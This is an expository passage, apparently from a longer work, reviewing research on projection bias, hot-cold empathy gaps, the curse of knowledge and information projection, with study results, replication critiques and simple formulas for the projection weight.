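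Ownership also changes what people want. People usually demand more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it, a pattern called the endowment effect. The usual explanation is loss aversion: a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. In 1995, Loewenstein and Adler showed students a coffee mug and asked them to predict the lowest price they would accept for it if they owned it. The students then received real mugs and answered again. An earlier version (2000) of Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin's paper reports that 14 students at Carnegie Mellon University predicted an average of $3.73 and then asked for $5.40, while 22 students at the University of Pittsburgh predicted $3.27 and asked for $4.56. Students who received a mug without first making a prediction asked for even more, so reluctance to state a high price does not fully explain the low predictions.

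### Changes that last

Some states, such as being healthy or being on dialysis, last for years. In a 1978 study that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, healthy people rated life on chronic dialysis at 0.39 on average, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. Under the projection bias model, healthy people know that patients get used to the treatment, but they give too much weight to how it would feel to someone who isn't used to it.

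Defining the rating scale more precisely made patients and healthy people disagree more about life with an illness, which is evidence against the idea that they disagree because they use the scale differently. Healthy people's ratings also fell further from the patients' own when researchers drew their attention to other parts of a patient's life, so thinking only about the illness doesn't seem to explain the disagreement either. Asking them to think about how people adapt sometimes brought the two sets of ratings closer. People waiting for a kidney transplant also mispredicted their own quality of life. Those who received a kidney had predicted a better life than they reported a year later, while those who did not had predicted a worse one.

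The healthy person overestimates how intensely an event will make them feel, an error psychologists call the impact bias, whereas the full diner underestimates a future feeling. Van Boven and colleagues argue that the two results are compatible, because in both cases people overlook their own active responses to a situation. They don't foresee how they will cope with bad news and recover from it. They also don't foresee how strongly they will want to escape hunger or embarrassment, or how much that will change their choices.

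They also suggest that attention matters. People who had recently ended a relationship underestimated how bad they would feel on Valentine's Day, perhaps because the day kept reminding them of the loss, whereas daily routine distracts people from most disappointments. This is a reasonable way to reconcile the findings, but it makes the direction of an error hard to predict, because a forecaster would have to work out what the person will be paying attention to, which is part of what forecasters find hard to imagine.

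### Two judgments about another person

Predicting someone else's reaction requires a second judgment. In the dual judgment model of Van Boven and his co-authors, people first imagine their own reaction and then adjust it for how they think the other person differs from them. Most earlier research on projection studied only the second judgment, by asking how similar people think others are to them. The model implies that someone can judge the similarity perfectly and still mispredict the other person's reaction, because they were wrong about their own.

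Suppose a host has just eaten, a guest has not, and both would value a meal at 10 when hungry and 2 when full. The host predicts that they would value it at 6.8 if hungry, and predicts the same for the guest because they correctly believe that their tastes are identical. Their error shows that the earlier formula's implication, that even heavy projection is harmless when the target agrees with the predictor, holds only if the predictor knows what their own answer would be in the target's state. If only half of the host's prediction came from their own imagined answer and the rest from accurate information about the guest, the error would fall from 3.2 to 1.6. For a target with identical tastes, the error is *w* × α × the difference in value between the two states, here 0.5 × 0.4 × 8.

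In the first study, most students mentioned changing places with stranded hikers. A second study tested the model more directly. Researchers stopped people on their way into a campus gym and offered them a bottle of water for filling in a survey. They randomly assigned people to complete it either just before or just after at least 20 minutes of hard exercise. Participants read about three hikers lost without food or water and judged whether hunger or thirst would be more unpleasant.

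Before exercise, 57% of people thought the hikers would suffer more from thirst, compared with 88% after exercise. The share who thought the hikers would regret leaving water behind more than food rose from 52% to 82%. When people predicted their own feelings in the hikers' place, the shares rose by similar amounts, from 61% to 92% for thirst and from 61% to 88% for regret. The hikers were imaginary, so the study can't show which group was closer to the truth, but the two groups could not both be right.

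According to the model, present thirst should affect predictions about the hikers only by changing what people predict for themselves. The data fitted this, since neither exercise nor thirst had any further link with predictions about the hikers once the researchers controlled for self-predictions. If people had moved in a single step from their present feelings to the hikers' feelings, as a simple anchoring-and-adjustment account implies, some direct link should have remained. This evidence is weaker than the evidence that exercise affects predictions, because it rests on correlations between answers to two very similar questions, and people may simply have wanted their answers to match. In a similar study with hikers lost in winter, being cold outdoors shifted predictions in the same way, but not when the hiker's politics opposed the participant's.

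People will imagine themselves even in experiences they could never have, as the readers of Tom's and Sheila's stories did. Those readers put themselves in the character's place more if they could think of something similar in their own lives, with an average rating of 1.85 compared with 1.24 for the others. But a similar experience doesn't guarantee insight. In another study, new mothers felt more empathy for other new mothers than pregnant women who had never given birth did, and felt that they understood them better, but they were no more accurate at identifying what those mothers were thinking.

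### Owners and buyers

Projection is easy to measure in prices, and real owners and buyers, unlike the hikers, can state the right answer. In two experiments from 2000, Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein gave coffee mugs to some participants and asked for their lowest selling price. The others, as buyers, stated the most they would pay. Each group then estimated the other's price.

| Role | Own price | Estimate of the other side's price | Other side's actual price |
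|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | $5.78 | $3.30 | $1.69 |
| Buyers | $1.69 | $4.18 | $5.78 |

Both groups knew that owners would value the mug more, but they underestimated the difference. Owners overestimated the buyers' price by $1.61, and buyers underestimated the owners' price by $1.60. The actual difference was $4.09, so the projection weight *w* is about 0.39 in both directions. This number combines both steps of the dual judgment model, because each group was predicting other people who were also in a different state. Loewenstein and colleagues describe one of these experiments, in which participants earned a reward for accurate estimates, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

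A later study with 76 undergraduates compared chocolate bars, which people buy for pleasure, with highlighter pens, which they buy for use. Owners of chocolate wanted $2.52 for it and buyers would pay $1.06. For highlighters the prices were closer, at $1.66 and $0.97. Owners and buyers also predicted each other's prices less accurately for chocolate. Buyers underestimated the owners' price by $1.41 for chocolate and $0.56 for highlighters, and owners overestimated the buyers' price by $1.17 for chocolate and $0.54 for highlighters.

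Van Boven and colleagues conclude that empathy gaps are larger when emotions are stronger. The gaps were larger in dollars, but the projection weight, the share of their own valuation that people project, hardly changed for owners (about 0.80 for chocolate and 0.78 for highlighters). For buyers, it was about 0.97 for chocolate and 0.81 for highlighters. Most of the extra error therefore came from a larger difference between owners' and buyers' valuations, not from a higher projection weight. The weights are also about twice as high as in the mug studies.

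Such errors can cost the predictor money. In another experiment, each participant acted as a buyer's agent, with $10 from the experimenter and one chance to make an offer for a stranger's mug. An agent whose offer was high enough kept the change. On average, agents predicted that owners would accept $5.45 and offered $6.19, but owners wanted $7.38. Only a quarter of the offers succeeded, and the agents earned an average of $0.93. An offer of $8 would have had a 75% chance of success and earned $1.50 on average. The agents' offers made sense given their mistaken beliefs about what owners would accept.

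In a follow-up, giving agents a mug of their own raised their offers from $5.36 to $6.24. Having a mug gave them no information about the owners they were dealing with, so the increase supports the idea that they had been unable to imagine the effect of ownership.

When agents traded four times and saw the result each time, their offers rose. But when the experimenters then gave the owners a different object of similar retail value, the agents' first offers were again far below what the owners wanted. The agents seem to have learned what a particular object would sell for without learning that people value things more once they own them.

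### Embarrassment and obedience

Social pressure is harder to imagine than a missed meal, because from a distance it may seem easy to ignore. In a 2005 study, researchers offered some participants $5 to dance to Rick James's song "Super Freak" in front of a large audience. Others in the same room only imagined the offer. Both groups predicted what a randomly chosen person facing the real offer would do.

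| Situation and person | Would dance for $5 | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|
| Real offer, oneself | 8% | $53 |
| Real offer, prediction for another | 31% | $19 |
| Imagined offer, oneself | 31% | $21 |
| Imagined offer, prediction for another | 36% | $13 |

People who only imagined being offered money to dance were almost four times as likely to say they would do it as people who really faced the offer. They also reported thinking less about how others would judge them, relative to the money. For the same reason, they overestimated how likely another person was to dance.

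Once people faced the real offer and were in the same state as the target, they understood their own reluctance, but they still greatly overestimated how willing someone else would be to accept. People tend to believe that they are more easily embarrassed than others, so they adjusted away from their own reaction when predicting the other person's. They would have been more accurate if they had projected more.

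The awkwardness of saying no is a milder kind of social pressure. People who need help underestimate by as much as half how many others will agree to a direct request, apparently because they don't appreciate how uncomfortable it is to refuse.

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s are the most famous case of people underestimating how much a situation affects behavior. An experimenter told each participant to give another person what seemed to be electric shocks, increasing step by step to 450 volts. Milgram described the procedure to 14 psychology students and asked how many people out of 100 would continue to the end. Their average answer was about 1, and the highest was 3. In the experiment he reported in 1963, 26 of the 40 participants continued to the end. When he asked other people what they themselves would do, all of them expected to stop before the last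 shock.

The dual judgment model explains these forecasts well. Students in a quiet classroom do not feel the experimenter's presence or the difficulty of defying him, so they predict that they would refuse and assume that most others would too. But Milgram did not vary the forecasters' emotional state, so other explanations are possible. The students may not have realised how much harder it is to stop after giving twenty shocks, each only slightly stronger than the last. People may also have described how they hoped they would behave. The dancing study is a better test of the empathy gap, because people in the same room answered the same question with and without the pressure.

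### Why remembering a state helps so little

*Visceral Drives in Retrospect* (Nordgren, van der Pligt and van Harreveld, 2006) found that people's present state also biases their judgments of how past states affected them, so having often been hungry, tired or embarrassed may not correct their predictions. In one experiment, participants took a memory test while ice water caused them pain, which lowered their performance. Later they judged how far the pain and various personal factors had affected their results, some while the ice water hurt them again and others in comfort. Those in comfort underestimated the effect of the pain, although they had felt it not long before. Only those in pain again judged it accurately.

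The researchers also told participants to correct for the influence of their present state, but the participants could not. Knowing that a bias exists doesn't tell people how large it is. A comfortable person has to guess how much they are underestimating the pain's influence, and they make that guess while still comfortable.

Read and van Leeuwen suggest that this happens because people partly reconstruct the past from what they know and feel in the present. For example, people remember their old political views as closer to their current ones than they really were. Remembering a hot state is therefore rather like predicting one. People may remember that the water hurt but not how the pain affected their thinking. Emotions direct attention, make some events feel closer than others, affect how people interpret ambiguous facts and push them toward certain actions. Van Boven and his co-authors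 argue that people have little introspective access to these effects even while they are happening, and so have little to remember.

Childbirth is an example with higher stakes. In a 1984 study, women surveyed a month before labour, and again in its early stages, preferred to avoid anaesthesia. As their discomfort grew, they shifted strongly toward wanting it. Schilbach notes that the pattern holds even for women who have given birth before. The shift does not show which preference a doctor should follow, since the earlier one may reflect a considered view of the risks.

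Poor memory for hot states also affects how people judge others. In Nordgren's later experiments, people in a cold state attributed someone's impulsive behaviour to their character, while those feeling the relevant emotion gave it more weight. Participants who weren't hungry judged impulsive eating less favourably than hungry participants did. The students who refused to wear a sandwich board judged the person who agreed in much the same way.

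People's present state can also affect their judgments of policy. In experiments published in 2011, Nordgren, Banas and MacDonald asked people to assess interrogation by cold, sleep deprivation and solitary confinement. People who were a little cold, tired or socially excluded at the time were more likely to call the matching practice torture and to say that it should be forbidden. The experiments don't show which state leads to the right judgment, although a calm official is surely more likely to underestimate the pain than to overestimate it.

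Too much recent experience can also mislead people about how others will react. People who copied out a mildly funny joke five times found it less amusing than people who copied it once, and they also thought others would find it less amusing on first hearing. They had first read the joke themselves only minutes earlier, but repetition had dulled their reaction and they did not allow for the change.

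### Weaker results and better tests

Some of the evidence comes from very small samples. Schilbach cautions about a 2007 study that asked 13 recovering heroin addicts how much they would pay for an extra dose of their heroin substitute. For a dose that day, the median was $75 shortly before their scheduled dose and $50 just after it. For a dose the following week, the medians were $60 and $35. The difference was $25 in both cases, as strong projection would produce, but with only 13 people, much of this result may be due to chance.

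A replication of another small study had mixed results. In the original, Kramer and colleagues gave 33 adults salty pretzels and asked whether they would like pretzels or water the next day. Of these adults, 21% chose pretzels, compared with 66% of 32 others who had not been made thirsty and answered after a lecture. *"These pretzels are making me thirsty" so I'll have water tomorrow* (Mazachowsky, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) reports a replication in one laboratory with 198 students, who were randomly assigned to eat pretzels or sit quietly. In this test, 20% of the pretzel-eaters and 21% of the others chose pretzels for the next day. The researchers also asked 63 students after lectures, and 32% chose pretzels, about half the 66% in the original study.

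This counts against the original comparison, which confounded thirst with the place where people answered, but it is weaker evidence against projection bias in general. The pretzels raised thirst only slightly, from 1.73 to 1.93 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the difference was not statistically significant, although the pretzel-eaters did drink more water afterwards. Most students preferred water anyway, so thirst could do little to make pretzels less popular.

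Mazachowsky and colleagues found that thirstier students were more likely to choose water for the next day, whether or not they had eaten pretzels. They interpret this as present thirst influencing the choice, but the correlation can't show that the students chose wrongly, because someone who is often thirsty will probably be thirsty the next day too and is right to choose water.

A study of thirst had a more positive result. Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Projection of visceral needs*, set out to replicate and extend the earlier work, and found that people projected thirst onto others more when the researchers made them thirsty and did not let them drink. A need that people have just satisfied may therefore have little effect, so some experiments could appear to fail because participants were able to satisfy the need before they answered.

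Many of these studies lack a correct answer to compare with the predictions. In *Failures in Forecasting*, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023) avoided this problem by asking workers how willing they were to continue a tedious task. They had some workers do more of the task than others before answering, so that some were fresh and others tired. As expected, the tired workers were less willing to continue. A separate group, who also did the task, then predicted the workers' answers.

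Predictors who were in the same state as the workers were accurate on the whole. Fresh predictors substantially overestimated how willing tired workers would be to work, and tired predictors underestimated how willing fresh workers would be. The experimenters had created this difference in tastes and made it obvious to everyone, so the predictors could not reasonably treat their own tiredness as evidence about a fresh worker. In another version of the experiment, workers also mispredicted their own future willingness to continue.

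## Failing to set aside what one knows

The curse of knowledge is the tendency to predict a less informed mind as if it knew part of what the predictor knows. Someone who has learned the answer to a question can't go back to not knowing it, so they have to estimate what they would have thought without it. People tend to leave some of their own knowledge in that estimate.

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, measured this failure using company earnings. Fifty-one students at the Wharton business school read reports on eight real but little-known companies, with figures up to 1979, and forecast each company's earnings per share for 1980. Two months later, other students read the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings added and tried to predict the first group's average forecast. The researchers paid this second group for accuracy. The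 1980 figure should have made no difference, because the first group had never seen it.

Economic models usually assume that people can ignore such information. If I know everything you know and more, my best guess of your forecast is simply the forecast that your information supports. Camerer and colleagues wrote the failure to do this as a formula:

**prediction = w × informed estimate + (1 − w) × uninformed estimate**

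Here the informed estimate is the actual 1980 earnings and the uninformed estimate is the first group's average forecast. The weight *w* is the projection weight, applied to knowledge. If the first group expected a company to earn $3.00 a share and it actually earned $4.00, a student with a *w* of 0.6 will predict that the first group forecast $3.60.

Camerer and colleagues reported *w* separately for each company. Madarász (2012), in *Information Projection*, summarises the results as a bias of 60% in individual judgments and 30% in market prices. The individual judgments came from 32 business students in Chicago, 13 of whom learned the right answer after each prediction. Those 13 did no better than the rest, although the group was too small to reveal anything but a large improvement. Another 31 Chicago students made the same predictions without knowing the 1980 earnings, and their errors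 had no consistent direction. The bias therefore came from the extra information, not from the difficulty of guessing other people's forecasts.

The market prices came from two groups of nine Wharton students, who traded assets that paid out the average forecast of the uninformed group. Traders who let the 1980 earnings influence their trades could lose money. Prices still settled between the uninformed and informed estimates. After trading, however, the students' judgments were about half as biased as those of the individuals in Chicago, a reduction that was statistically significant for three of the eight companies.

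Camerer and colleagues attribute the improvement to the less biased traders, who traded more actively and seemed to know they were less biased. But these traders made only about 56% of the bids, offers and acceptances, which seems too small a difference to halve the bias on its own. The comparison is also between students at two different universities.

### Paying for harmful information

If knowing the answer makes predictions worse, people who understood this would avoid learning it. Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, tested whether people avoid it. Fourteen students had ten minutes to solve a puzzle that required insight, and 99 others each predicted how long one of them would take. The fourteen took 422 seconds on average, counting the full 600 seconds for the eight who never finished. Predictors who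 did not know the solution guessed 281 seconds on average, and those who did guessed 216.

Both averages were too low, perhaps partly because predictors earned a cent for every second they predicted but nothing if the solver finished sooner, which could have made them cautious. But both groups faced the same rule, so it does not explain why those who knew the solution guessed 65 seconds less. They also earned less, $1.46 compared with $1.77, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

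Another 53 students could tie their own pay to either kind of predictor, and 33 of them chose one who knew the solution. In a second experiment, students tried to spot the one difference between two pictures that alternated on a screen, such as a missing shadow under a helicopter. Such differences are hard to find but obvious once someone points them out. Almost a third of the students were willing to pay to learn the answer before estimating how many of their classmates would find it. According to Madarász, 20% found it, while students who bought the answer estimated 55% and those without it estimated 30%.

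People can learn to avoid this mistake. In a third experiment, the effect shrank with experience, particularly when participants saw how others had performed. In a small earlier study, Camerer auctioned the 1980 earnings to 18 people who had to predict the uninformed forecasts. Most offered money for the figures at first, but hardly any did after four rounds. They may have learned only that this kind of information was useless for this task, much as the agents who bought mugs from strangers seem to have learned only about mugs.

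### Tapped songs and misunderstood messages

Elizabeth Newton's 1990 study of tapped songs is the best-known demonstration of the curse of knowledge. A tapper chose a song from a list and tapped out its rhythm for a listener, who had to name it. Tappers predicted that listeners would identify about 50% of the songs, but listeners identified only three of 120 (2.5%).

If a listener who knew the title would always give it, the tappers' projection weight was (50 − 2.5)/(100 − 2.5), or about 0.49. Tappers hear the melody in their heads as they tap, while listeners hear only the taps.

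In two later studies that Madarász describes, bystanders who knew the title but did no tapping also greatly overestimated how many listeners would recognise the song, while bystanders who did not know the title did not. Knowing the song was therefore enough to produce the error, which counts against the explanation that tappers were overrating their own skill rather than showing a curse of knowledge.

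Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly, who ran the study of uninformed bystanders in 2002, also found that people who speak directly to a listener overestimate how well the listener understands them. Justin Kruger and colleagues found the same for e-mail in 2005. Speakers know what they mean by an ambiguous sentence, so they hear that meaning in it, much as the students who had read about Tom's evening heard sarcasm in his message.

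People overestimate how much they reveal by accident, a bias Thomas Gilovich and colleagues called the illusion of transparency. They found that people overestimate how often others detect their emotions and lies.

### False beliefs in adults

In all these experiments the target lacks some information. It is harder to predict a target who believes something false. Psychologists test children on this with a story in which a girl puts a ball in a box and leaves, and someone moves the ball to a cupboard. When asked where the girl will look when she returns, young children often name the cupboard, where they know the ball is. Adults find the question trivial, so a yes-or-no version can't show whether their own knowledge still influences them.

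Birch and Bloom used a more sensitive measure in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007). Adults read that Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another of four containers and rearranges them so that a red one stands where the blue one had been. Participants estimated the probability that Vicki would look first in each container. Some had read that the violin was in the red container, some that it was in the purple one, and some only that Denise had moved it.

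Vicki knows none of this, so the three groups should have given the same answers. But participants who knew the violin was in the red container gave a 34% chance that she would look there, compared with 23% among those who did not know where it was. They gave the blue container, where Vicki had left it, 59% rather than 71%. Knowing that the violin was in the purple container had no significant effect. Birch and Bloom concluded that adults' knowledge distorts their predictions when they can find a plausible reason for someone else to act on it. Vicki might go to the red container because it stands where the blue one used to be, but she has no reason to go to the purple one.

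Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, wanted to use this task to compare how well people reason about other minds. When their first experiment found no effect, they ran six more, for a total of 3,074 participants. Birch and Bloom had about 50 participants in each group. The table shows the average probability that participants assigned to the red container, with Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt's seven experiments pooled.

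| What participants knew | Birch and Bloom | Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt |
|---|---|---|
| Violin is in the red container | 34% | 26% |
| Violin is in the purple container | 19% | 21% |
| Violin has moved, location unknown | 23% | 21% |

The effect of knowing the violin's location fell from 11 points to about 5, or from 0.47 to 0.20 standard deviations. A study of the original size would have had only about a 17% chance of detecting an effect that small. The projection weight given by the formula drops from about 0.14 to 0.06. In the pooled data, participants who knew the violin was in the red container also gave the blue container nearly the same probability as those who did not know where the violin was.

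Even the small remaining effect may not be purely egocentric. In one of the seven experiments, participants gave the red container a higher chance when they knew the violin was in the *purple* one, and when the story said that Denise rearranged the containers but did not mention her touching the violin. Knowledge that the violin was in the red container can't explain either result. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt suggest that holding two conflicting views of the scene may interfere with people's answers, and that some participants may respond to what they think the experimenter wants.

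Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt conclude that the effect may matter little in everyday life. That seems right for stories like Vicki's, but their result concerns one task, in which the story spells out exactly what Vicki saw and participants only have to keep track of it. A tapper has to imagine what the listener hears, and the projection weight in that task was about eight times as large. *A new paper and pencil task reveals adult false belief reasoning bias* (Coburn, Bernstein and Begeer, 2014) also found a bias, using a different version of the moved-object task in which adults could answer anywhere along a continuous scale.

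### Why knowledge is hard to set aside

One proposed cause is failed inhibition, in which people know that the target lacks a fact but don't fully suppress that fact in their own thinking. This is Goldman's quarantining problem applied to beliefs. Because suppressing a thought takes effort, failed inhibition would explain why adults in the experiment with the director and the trucks made more mistakes when they had a second task.

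The other proposed cause is misplaced fluency, where fluency means how easily a thought comes to mind. Once people know an answer, they think of it easily and take this as a sign that it is obvious to everyone. The reverse mistake could lead someone to assume that what they find difficult must be difficult for an AI.

Camerer and colleagues give an example that fits fluency better than inhibition. Diamond Shamrock, a chemicals company, earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The report that both groups read said that an acquisition had cut 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share and would matter less in 1980. A reader who knows the 1980 figure sees that this sentence explains nearly the whole increase, and assumes that any careful reader would rely on it. A reader without the figure sees it as one remark among many. The informed reader could ignore the $3.66 figure and still misjudge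 what the other would predict, because knowing the figure has changed which parts of the report seem important.

The inhibition and fluency accounts make different predictions about people who have seen a question before but never learned the answer. On the inhibition account, these people should judge the question's difficulty normally, because they have no answer to suppress. On the fluency account, the question's familiarity alone could make them think more people know the answer. The accounts also differ on what should reduce the bias. More time and fewer distractions would make it easier to suppress a fact, but they would not correct someone who sincerely believes the question is easy. If fluency is the cause, it might help to warn people that an answer feels obvious only because they have already seen it.

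*Hindsight Bias and False-Belief Reasoning From Preschool to Old Age* (2021) bears on whether a single mechanism explains all these errors. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning how something turned out, that it was more predictable than it was, and the person misjudged is often one's own past self. Both hindsight bias and false-belief errors appeared across the lifespan, but people more prone to one were not more prone to the other. If both came from a general weakness in suppressing what one knows, the same people should be prone to both. However, imprecise measurement of individuals can hide a real correlation, and Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt judged the violin task too unreliable for comparing one adult with another. It is quite possible that inhibition matters more in stories about moved objects and fluency more in judging how hard a puzzle is.

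### Information projection

Madarász's model leaves the mechanism open and describes what people wrongly believe. He divides information into separate pieces, which he calls signals. For each signal that a person knows, they exaggerate the probability that someone else knows it too:

**believed probability = (1 − ρ) × true probability + ρ**

The strength of the bias is ρ (rho), which runs from 0 to 1. If a colleague has a 10% chance of having heard about a cancelled meeting and ρ is 0.3, a person who knows about the cancellation will estimate that chance at 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3, or 37%. The model assumes no bias for signals the person does not know.

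Madarász illustrates the consequences with a dinner party. Alex cooks either fish or meat for Tanya. He is equally likely to be kind and try to cook what she prefers, or to be selfish and cook what he prefers. Their tastes are independent, and Alex's only hint about hers is right two times out of three. A kind Alex therefore serves the dish Tanya prefers with probability 2/3, and a selfish Alex does so with probability 1/2.

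If Tanya reasons correctly, the right dish raises her estimate of the probability that Alex is kind from 1/2 to 4/7, and the wrong dish lowers it to 2/5. If she projects fully (ρ = 1), she assumes that Alex knows her taste as well as she does, so she thinks a kind Alex would never get the dish wrong. The right dish then raises her estimate to 2/3, and the wrong dish lowers it to zero, so she overreacts to both outcomes. Since the right dish arrives 7 times out of 12, her estimate averages 7/12 × 2/3 = 7/18, or about 39%, which is below the true probability of 50%.

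The same reasoning applies to anyone who judges a decision after learning how it turned out. Once a scan shows where a large tumour is, a reviewer can find the faint early trace on the original X-ray and may conclude that a competent radiologist would have seen it. Madarász shows that radiologists who expect such reviews have reason to order tests that duplicate what the reviewer will learn later, even when the patient doesn't need them. They also have reason to avoid a test, such as an early mammogram, whose ambiguous result will look clear in hindsight.

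This model and the formula of Camerer and colleagues give similar answers for the students who predicted earnings forecasts, because the informed group knew everything the uninformed group knew. The answers differ when each person knows something the other does not. Suppose Anna and Ben are investigating a theft, and each has found a clue the other hasn't seen. If Anna projects information, she thinks Ben probably has both clues, so she overestimates how much he knows. If she anchors on her own opinion instead, she predicts his opinion will be close to hers, as if he had not taken full account of his own clue. Madarász shows that such anchoring is generally inconsistent with his model, in which people always exaggerate what others know.

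### Expecting the bias in others

People who project what they know onto others may also notice when others do it to them. An employee often sees that a manager expects too much because the manager already knows the solution. Madarasz, Danz and Wang (2014), in *Biases of Others*, tested this by having better-informed "principals" judge the performance of less informed "agents". The principals overestimated how well the agents should do. The agents' choice of payment scheme and their guesses of the principals' estimates both showed that they expected this.

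The typical participant in *The Biases of Others* (Madarász, Danz and Wang, 2018) thought that others held biased beliefs but underestimated the bias. The paper also attributes this underestimate to projection. Agents know what they themselves don't know, project that knowledge onto the principal, and so assume that the principal partly understands their position. In the model, a single number, ρ, determines how strongly a person projects, and its square helps determine how far they underestimate other people's projection onto them. The participants' answers fitted this relationship closely.

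Krueger and Clement's students had also expected other people to project, but they did not correct their own projection. Both results suggest that people can know that others project and still not notice when they do it themselves.

### When the target knows more

The curse of knowledge arises when the predictor knows something that the target does not. In *Children Are Cursed*, Birch and Bloom asked children aged three to five what another person would know. The children, especially the younger ones, overestimated the other person's knowledge, but only when they themselves knew more. They did not underestimate it when they knew less. This asymmetry fits Madarász's assumption that people project the signals they have but are not biased about the ones they lack.

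A predictor who knows less than the target can still be badly wrong, but from ignorance rather than projection. A chess beginner will usually fail to predict a grandmaster's next move, even if they completely ignore the move they would make themselves. Reducing the projection weight helps only if the predictor has some idea of the target's answer to use instead of their own, and the beginner has none.

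Lacking knowledge and failing to set aside one's own can look the same from outside. A beginner with nothing better to go on may predict that a grandmaster will play the beginner's own move, as would someone with a projection weight of 1. One can tell the two failures apart by supplying the missing information. If the beginner hears the grandmaster's reasons and then predicts correctly, they lacked knowledge. The tappers, by contrast, already knew that the listener had not been told the title, and they still predicted a 50% success rate.

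Many predictors know things the other mind doesn't and also lack some of what it knows. A patient may leave out a symptom because it seems too obvious to mention, and also be unable to guess what the doctor will make of the others. Someone who gives instructions to an AGI could likewise leave out what seems obvious to them and be unable to foresee what it will do with knowledge they don't have.

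## Which minds people project onto, human and non-human

In most of the experiments so far, students predicted other students. People also have to predict rivals, foreigners, pets and, if they are religious, gods, and they project onto some of these much more than onto others.

In 2004, the psychologist Daniel Ames proposed that people project onto a target that seems similar to them, and rely on a stereotype of the target's group when it seems different. *Polar Opposites* (2012), an article by the psychologists Ed O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth in The Jury Expert, describes one of his studies. College students projected their own preferences, on matters such as body piercings and capital punishment, onto students at their own university but not onto students at other universities.

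Ames's idea changes the formula for the projection weight *w* in two ways. The weight now depends on how similar the target seems, and the rest of the prediction comes from a stereotype, which may be wrong:

**prediction = (1 − w) × stereotype + w × own answer**

Suppose the host who likes six chillies is cooking for a guest who would like five. The host associates the guest's country with bland food and, going by the stereotype alone, would guess one chilli. If the guest seems similar and *w* is 0.6, the host will use 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 6 = 4 chillies, which is one too few. If the guest seems foreign and *w* is 0.1, the host will use 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5, which is 3.5 too few. Projecting less makes the prediction worse here because the stereotype is further from the truth than the host's own taste.

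Research on groups shows a similar pattern. Psychologists call a group that someone belongs to an ingroup and any other group an outgroup. To measure projection, they typically have people rate themselves and a group on the same list of traits, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of ratings. Riketta et al. (2008), in *They cooperate with us*, note that people commonly project onto ingroups but not significantly onto outgroups. In Robbins and Krueger's 2005 meta-analysis, the average correlation was positive but small for outgroups and much stronger for ingroups.

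They also found stronger projection onto ingroups that experimenters had created in the laboratory than onto real social categories, even though membership of a made-up group means very little. This fits Dawes's argument that one's own answer deserves the most weight when there is no other evidence, since people know nothing else about such a group.

Projecting less onto outgroups can also be reasonable. One's own choice is weaker evidence when *s*, the probability that the target comes from the same population, is low. Someone from another country may well have different tastes in food, so *s* is lower for a prediction about what they want for dinner, but hardly lower for a prediction about how much a burn would hurt them. A sensible predictor would therefore judge similarity separately for each question.

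### Cold, thirst and political opponents

O'Brien and Ellsworth tested whether people do this, using bodily states unrelated to politics. In January 2011 they had an experimenter approach 120 students in Michigan, half in a warm library and half at a nearby bus stop, where the temperature averaged 6°F (about −14°C). The students read about a hiker who takes a break from a political campaign and gets lost in winter without food, water or extra clothes. For some, the hiker was a left-wing Democrat who supported gay rights, and for others a right-wing Republican who opposed them. The students then said whether hunger, thirst or cold was most unpleasant for the hiker.

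In a second experiment, 141 students ate salty snacks, some with a cup of water and some without, before reading the same story. The table shows how many chose cold in the first experiment and thirst in the second.

| Student's own state | Hiker with similar politics | Hiker with opposing politics |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors in the cold | 94% | 55% |
| Indoors | 57% | 63% |
| Snacks without water | 71% | 37% |
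| Snacks with water | 20% | 26% |

When the hiker shared the student's politics, being cold raised the share by 37 points and being thirsty raised it by 51. Neither state had a significant effect when the hiker was an opponent. Students' answers about what the hiker most regretted leaving behind followed the same pattern. In their paper on these experiments, *More Than Skin Deep*, O'Brien and Ellsworth conclude that the effect "evaporated" for political opponents. That is a little too strong for thirst, where an 11-point difference remained. With about 35 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest amount of projection.

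Ames's theory can't fully explain the result. Students who stopped projecting should have turned to a stereotype, but there is no obvious stereotype of Republicans or Democrats as people who don't mind the cold. Disagreement about gay rights seems to have made the students treat the hiker as fundamentally different from themselves, even in ways unrelated to the disagreement.

People can therefore also make the opposite error and project too little onto someone who is similar to them. On a scale from 0 to 10, students at the bus stop rated a hiker who shared their politics at 7.81 for coldness and an opponent at 5.76. Students in the library gave the opponent almost the same rating, 5.67. The story has no correct answer, but comfortable people usually underestimate how strongly a state like cold affects someone else. The students at the bus stop were cold themselves and could have used that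 feeling, but they judged the opponent as if they were indoors.

O'Brien and Ellsworth worry about what this means for people with little power. Nordgren's experiments on judgments of torture had led to the suggestion that lawmakers try interrogation methods on themselves, but lawmakers might not apply what they felt to a suspected terrorist. Being cold and hungry for an evening might also do little to help a well-off person understand someone who is homeless. Both predictions seem plausible, but the two experiments, which used a hiker and a political disagreement, don't directly support either.

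A follow-up study is less convincing. O'Brien and Ellsworth asked 62 University of Michigan students, before or after lunch, what percentage of a university's budget should go towards food. For their own university, hungry students said 19.2% and those who had eaten said 11.1%. For Ohio State, a rival, the figures were 11.2% and 10.9%. O'Brien and Ellsworth interpret this as evidence that people don't project their hunger onto dissimilar people. However, a hungry Michigan student would benefit from better food at Michigan but not at Ohio State, so self-interest explains the difference just as well.

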